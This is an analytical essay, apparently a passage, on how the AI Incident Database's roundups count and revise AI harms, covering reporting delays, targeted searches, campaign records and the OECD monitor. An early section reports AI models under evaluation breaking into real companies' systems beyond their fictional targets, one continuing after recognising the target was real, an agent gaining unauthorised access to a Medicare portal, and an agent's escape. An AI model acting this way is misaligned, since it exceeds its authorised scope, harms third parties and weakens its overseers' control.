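How often the press reports a harm does not measure how severe the harm could become. In February, Atherton wrote that the worst effects often arise when AI output reaches institutions such as courts and schools, which are slow to correct errors. Later cases support this. A purported facial-recognition error reportedly put a Tennessee woman in jail for months over a fraud in North Dakota (Incident 1416). A purportedly AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated in a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school (Incident 1492). The strike counts as one of the eight incident IDs in its category.

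The February batch also included a case that does not fit the thesis well. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page, Anthropic identified a purportedly Chinese state-linked group that had allegedly used Claude Code to automate 80% to 90% of a campaign of break-ins against roughly 30 targets (Incident 1263). The record had 34 reports by late November 2026. Atherton listed the incident but did not discuss it in the commentary.

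Developers measure a model's hacking skill by having it attack fictional targets, but in 2026 some models reached real ones. In July, OpenAI models reportedly compromised live infrastructure at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Incident 1604). In an evaluation that Anthropic ran with the security firm Irregular, Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly entered the systems of a real company whose web domain matched its fictional target's (Incident 1627). In four runs it continued after recognising that the target was probably real. An internal Anthropic model also compromised a real company's application, but stopped once it recognised that the host was real (Incident 1629).

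The August roundup included Incident 1604, but Incident 1627 came after the cutoff. Atherton promised that the noteworthy agent cases from late July would appear in the next edition. The AI Incident Database posted that edition, which covers August to October 2026, on 6 November and kept the heading "Patterns in This Batch". The database now has at least a dozen records of models under evaluation acting on real systems or the open internet, including models from Meta (Incident 1649) and Google (Incident 1700). In a similar case outside an evaluation, an OpenAI agent reportedly gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal during a research task (Incident 1707).

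None of these cases requires superintelligence. The break-in at the company with the matching domain began with a coincidence of names. *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) cites a forensic reconstruction that traced another agent's escape to a misconfigured server. Industrialized plausibility does not describe the cases either, because their danger does not depend on deceiving an audience with realistic media. The February claim's choice between superintelligence and industrialized plausibility was therefore too narrow. The claim also went beyond the evidence, since superintelligence is a prediction about future systems and an archive of past harms provides little evidence about whether it will come true.

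The recorded damage from the evaluations is still small. In Incident 1627 the model reached several hundred rows of live data, a minor harm compared with the Swedish investors' losses. But if a more capable model continued in the same way against a hospital or a power company, it could do far more harm than any single deepfake scam in these lists. Linford, citing Euronews, reports that the EU's AI Office has already sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first enforcement requests over agent breaches.

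A single incident can also involve larger losses than a whole category. Hackers reportedly used an internal AI tool in a $6.34 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance (Incident 1817), more than a hundred times the Swedish loss. It is unclear how much of the theft depended on the tool, so the full sum should not count as damage done by AI.

The roundups' count of agent incidents is also probably much too low. A fraud victim can go to the police or a newspaper, but a breach during a private test may stay unknown unless the developer or the target discloses it. In late September 2026, *Last Week in AI #345* (Last Week in AI, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed nine misalignment incidents. That same week Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Many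 of those episodes may have harmed nobody, but they outnumber the agent cases in the roundups by so much that the roundups' low count is not evidence that such behaviour is rare.

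## What the series shows about keeping an incident record up to date

A roundup's title names three months, but most of the incidents in it happened earlier. Of the 148 incidents that Atherton listed for May to July 2026, 56 have incident dates in those months. Another 35 date from January to April 2026, 41 from 2025 and 12 from 2020 to 2024, and four have no date. The roundup shows what the editors worked on that quarter, so a reader has to combine several roundups to find out what happened during those months.

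### Delay and the cutoff

Some harms become public much faster than others. A fraud can stay hidden for years until the police act. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly began in 2022 and used voice-changing software. By mid-November the scam was on the front page of the AI Incident Database as Incident 1824. Incident 1825, listed next to it, involved a self-driving bus that had hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November. The bus operator suspended the service, and a public notice followed.

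Because of such delays, the latest months always look quieter than they were. The table counts events by incident date in two successive editions.

| Month of event | Listed in May 2026 edition | Added in August 2026 edition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| March 2026 | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| April 2026 | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The May list alone shows incidents falling by three quarters between February and April. Three months later, most of that fall had disappeared because newer editions had added April events. Later editions may add still more, so the remaining decline is also weak evidence that incidents became less frequent.

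Delay also distorts the comparison between categories. Physical-system incidents rose from 7 to 18 between the two editions, but only 3 of the 7 and 4 of the 18 happened in the quarter their edition covered. Most of the increase came from older cases, such as a robotaxi collision in San Francisco in February 2025 (Incident 1537). Of the 11 incidents in the August edition's chatbot category, only one is dated within the quarter. Atherton warned that the clusters of vehicle and chatbot cases partly reflected what the editors had researched and processed.

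The August batch also has a cutoff, set by record number (Incident 1618) rather than by date. The batch includes a US State Department map that mislabelled African countries on 26 July (Incident 1616), but not the late-July agent incidents that Atherton held over. This lowers the August edition's count of agent incidents and raises the next one's, so comparing the two would exaggerate growth.

### The Kosovo search

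Editors also search for particular kinds of cases. Reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's 2026 election led Atherton to read the local coverage and work backwards to collect incidents that the press outside the country had mostly ignored. The batch contains 15 records from Kosovo, dated August 2025 to May 2026. Fourteen of them are among the 25 records in the political category. The other is a scam that imitated the public broadcaster to sell a cure for joint problems (Incident 1518).

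The search is large enough to reverse the apparent trend in political incidents. In the May edition, Atherton put 16 of 109 incidents in that category. The August figure is 25 of 148, or 11 of 133 without the Kosovo records. The May batch also included a concentrated search of news from Southeastern Europe and the Balkans. The second row of the table excludes the 12 May records from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, three of which were political.

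| Political incidents | May 2026 edition | August 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 16 of 109 (15%) | 25 of 148 (17%) |
| Without the records from these countries | 13 of 97 (13%) | 11 of 133 (8%) |

The second row doesn't give the true frequency either. Kosovo did hold an election, and ordinary monitoring would probably have found some of the fake videos. With the same hours spent on another country, Atherton might have found political cases there instead. The count also depends on how finely the editors divide the material into records. For example, they made separate records for videos of voters arriving at an airport to support the Kosovo politician Albin Kurti (Incident 1515) and similar videos of voters opposing him (Incident 1516).

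The search was still reasonable because Atherton and McGregor expect the archive to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting. They advise editors to search local outlets and use non-English terms when feasible. Following that advice makes the collection more representative, but it makes each batch harder to compare with the last. Researchers could correct for this if every record included whether the editor found the case through routine monitoring or a special search. The guide's incident fields do not include this information, and notes explaining a long gap between an event and its entry are optional.

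### Revising what is already there

Records keep changing after a roundup lists them. In the August list, Atherton gives the titles as they stood on publication and warns that editors may revise some of them. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to rewrite the record, reclassify it or remove it from the incident collection.

Changes to tags can alter counts as well. Editors tag each incident with the companies, people and systems involved, and sometimes merge two tags for the same company. The merged tag then covers more incidents than either did before, although no new incident has occurred. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers who study these tags to note the date they used the data.

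A revision can widen the set of events an incident record covers, as happened with Incident 1236. In the edition for August to October 2025, Atherton listed it under a title about the "Quantum AI Scam" alone. Quantum AI is a supposed trading platform that fraudsters advertise with imitation news sites and celebrity deepfakes. The current title in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1236* (2025) begins "Quantum AI and Related AI-Themed Investment Scams".

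Older versions of the Incident 1236 record remain in circulation. Atherton updated the 2025 edition on 7 March 2026, without listing the changes, but it still uses the incident's narrower title. The Japanese version of the record, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1236* (2025), also has the narrower title, and its machine-translated description predates the revision. Two people can therefore cite Incident 1236 and mean different things by it. Incident pages do link to an edit history, where researchers can find out what changed.

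### One campaign or many incidents?

Atherton announced in the 2025 edition that Incident 1236 would become "a central node" for scattered reports of the Quantum AI fraud. The incident now has 28 reports, including warnings from regulators in Hong Kong and Ireland, a study of more than 100 Facebook advertisements that impersonated Rishi Sunak while he was UK prime minister, and a BBC interview with a kitchen fitter who lost £75,000.

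Keeping all of this in one record shows that a fake endorsement in India and another in Ireland belong to the same pattern, and it stops a single fraud from filling the scam category with near-identical entries. But it also hides when and where people were harmed. The incident is dated 1 January 2020, which the editor's note describes as an approximate placeholder, while the oldest attached report is from 2023. A chart of incidents by date would show years of fraud in many countries as one event in January 2020.

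Separate records keep those details. In the AI Incident Database, one covers the Sunak advertisements (Incident 875) and another covers a scam using the British consumer journalist Martin Lewis and the broadcaster Lara Lewington (Incident 1411). Others involve the Irish politician Heather Humphreys (Incident 1207), the Indian author Sudha Murty (Incident 1388), Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin (Incident 1549), and the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. Including Incident 1236, the database has at least seven IDs for a fraud it could have recorded under one.

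The October 2026 guide permits records of both campaigns and single events. Atherton and McGregor allow one incident ID for a campaign if it is a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. A single event within the campaign can have its own ID if it has, for example, a separately documented victim, date or place that would help someone find it. One report may support both records. Editors should link the two records, but should not open a new one for every post or target.

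This rule works well for searching the archive but poorly for counting incidents, because the total includes both the campaign and its parts. Incident 1236 has also fit the rule less well since its revision, because nobody has publicly identified the operators and the "related" scams may be the work of unconnected groups copying one another. The record is now more useful as an index to a type of fraud than as an account of one operation.

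Paeth and colleagues found the same difficulty in Russian disinformation. A fake video about Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, had enough coverage for its own record. In other cases, journalists had merged many episodes into one story and left out the details an editor would need to separate them. How reporters frame a story can thus determine how many incidents are in the database.

### The work behind each record

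In May 2023, soon after the database indexed its 500th incident, Atherton, Lam and colleagues (2023) described the hardest parts of the job in *Editor's Story*. For Atherton, then a volunteer, these were establishing the exact chronology, who had deployed the system and who had been harmed, since an article may describe one victim and only allude to others. Kate Perkins, another volunteer, said that finding the first date of harm and the system's developer took time. Schwartz often had to find related articles because a report covered only part of a bigger story. For Lam, the most important challenge was deciding whether something was an incident at all.

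More staff would help with most of these tasks, though some of the facts editors want may never have been published. The editors took two and a half years to reach 500 incidents, but added 148 in one quarter of 2026. Atherton's 902 contributed incidents equal about half of the 1,828 IDs that existed by mid-November. If Atherton fell ill or left, the next batch might shrink sharply even if AI was causing as much harm as before.

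The database depends on grants, sponsors and donations. Its operators say on its website that they spend very little of their time and none of their budget on fundraising. The database's blog index lists a January 2026 post by McGregor called "Funding the AIID – Part I". In February 2024 the Collaborative announced a partnership with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes. The paper by Paeth and colleagues gives UL as the affiliation of three of its five authors, including McGregor.

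Incidents are added to the database faster than they are classified. When Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in 2024, only 214 had been classified under the database's main taxonomy of harms, and 188 under its taxonomy of technical causes. Software may close that gap. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system in which language models classify the database's incidents under five taxonomies, and a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers.

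Such labels still need checking. An automated classification on the page for Incident 1236 lists "AI" as the main cause of the Quantum AI fraud, but people ran the scam using AI, and the same classification also files the case under malicious actors. Better labels would not change which cases are included, because the software sorts only what the editors have already found.

### What news reports can teach

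Critics of the database argue that its reliance on the press limits what anyone can learn about why AI systems fail, and the evidence supports them. Paeth and colleagues found that reports of repeated accidents involving the same vehicle model often lack the technical details needed to tell one failure from another. The taxonomy of technical causes has to separate known causes from likely ones because public reports are incomplete.

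In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka accept that the database falls short as a tool for technical learning, but argue that its records still show how responsibility is assigned after an AI failure. The August 2026 batch offers some support for this. Five of the 19 titles in its category of legal, journalistic and other formal records mention sanctions, all against lawyers or litigants rather than the maker of an AI tool. This is useful evidence of whom courts blame for invented citations, even if no one knows why the model invented them.

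The archive is better evidence of how institutions respond in public than of whether they respond at all. Court sanctions are public and easy to find, but a company may compensate a customer privately or fix its product without announcing it. If a record lists no response, perhaps nobody acted, nobody reported the action, or no editor added it to the record.

### An automated alternative

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies AI incidents from the news. It listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,565 in early December, more than ten times the AIID's total. The monitor gained more entries in under three months than the AIID's editors had created in six years.

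The two totals measure different things. "Hazards" are potential harms, which the AIID records separately as "issues". One OECD entry is a warning by China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats, which contains no harmful event for the AIID to record. Another concerns a face-search company that left more than 9 million facial images in an unsecured database, which the OECD attributes to a misconfiguration. The AIID's but-for test would probably exclude that case.

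The monitor also publishes an AI-written reason for its classifications, so a reader can see why an event counts as an incident. Most AIID records offer less explanation, but the monitor's reasoning can be no better than the article it is based on. OECD's *Deepfake crypto scam impersonates Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest* (2024) covers one of the Quantum AI videos. Its summary relies on a warning from a security firm and mentions a risk of "substantial losses" without identifying anyone who lost money.

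Human editors are more likely than an automated system to miss cases, but less likely to include stories that do not belong. The OECD's broader coverage makes it better for finding leads, while the AIID is more useful for finding out which event a record covers and which reports support it.

The monitor also has the advantage of tracking other AI news, so the OECD can report that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news even though they seem to be getting more media attention. The AIID has no comparable denominator. But a share of the news is not a rate of harm per use of AI, and it could fall simply because journalists were writing more about new products.
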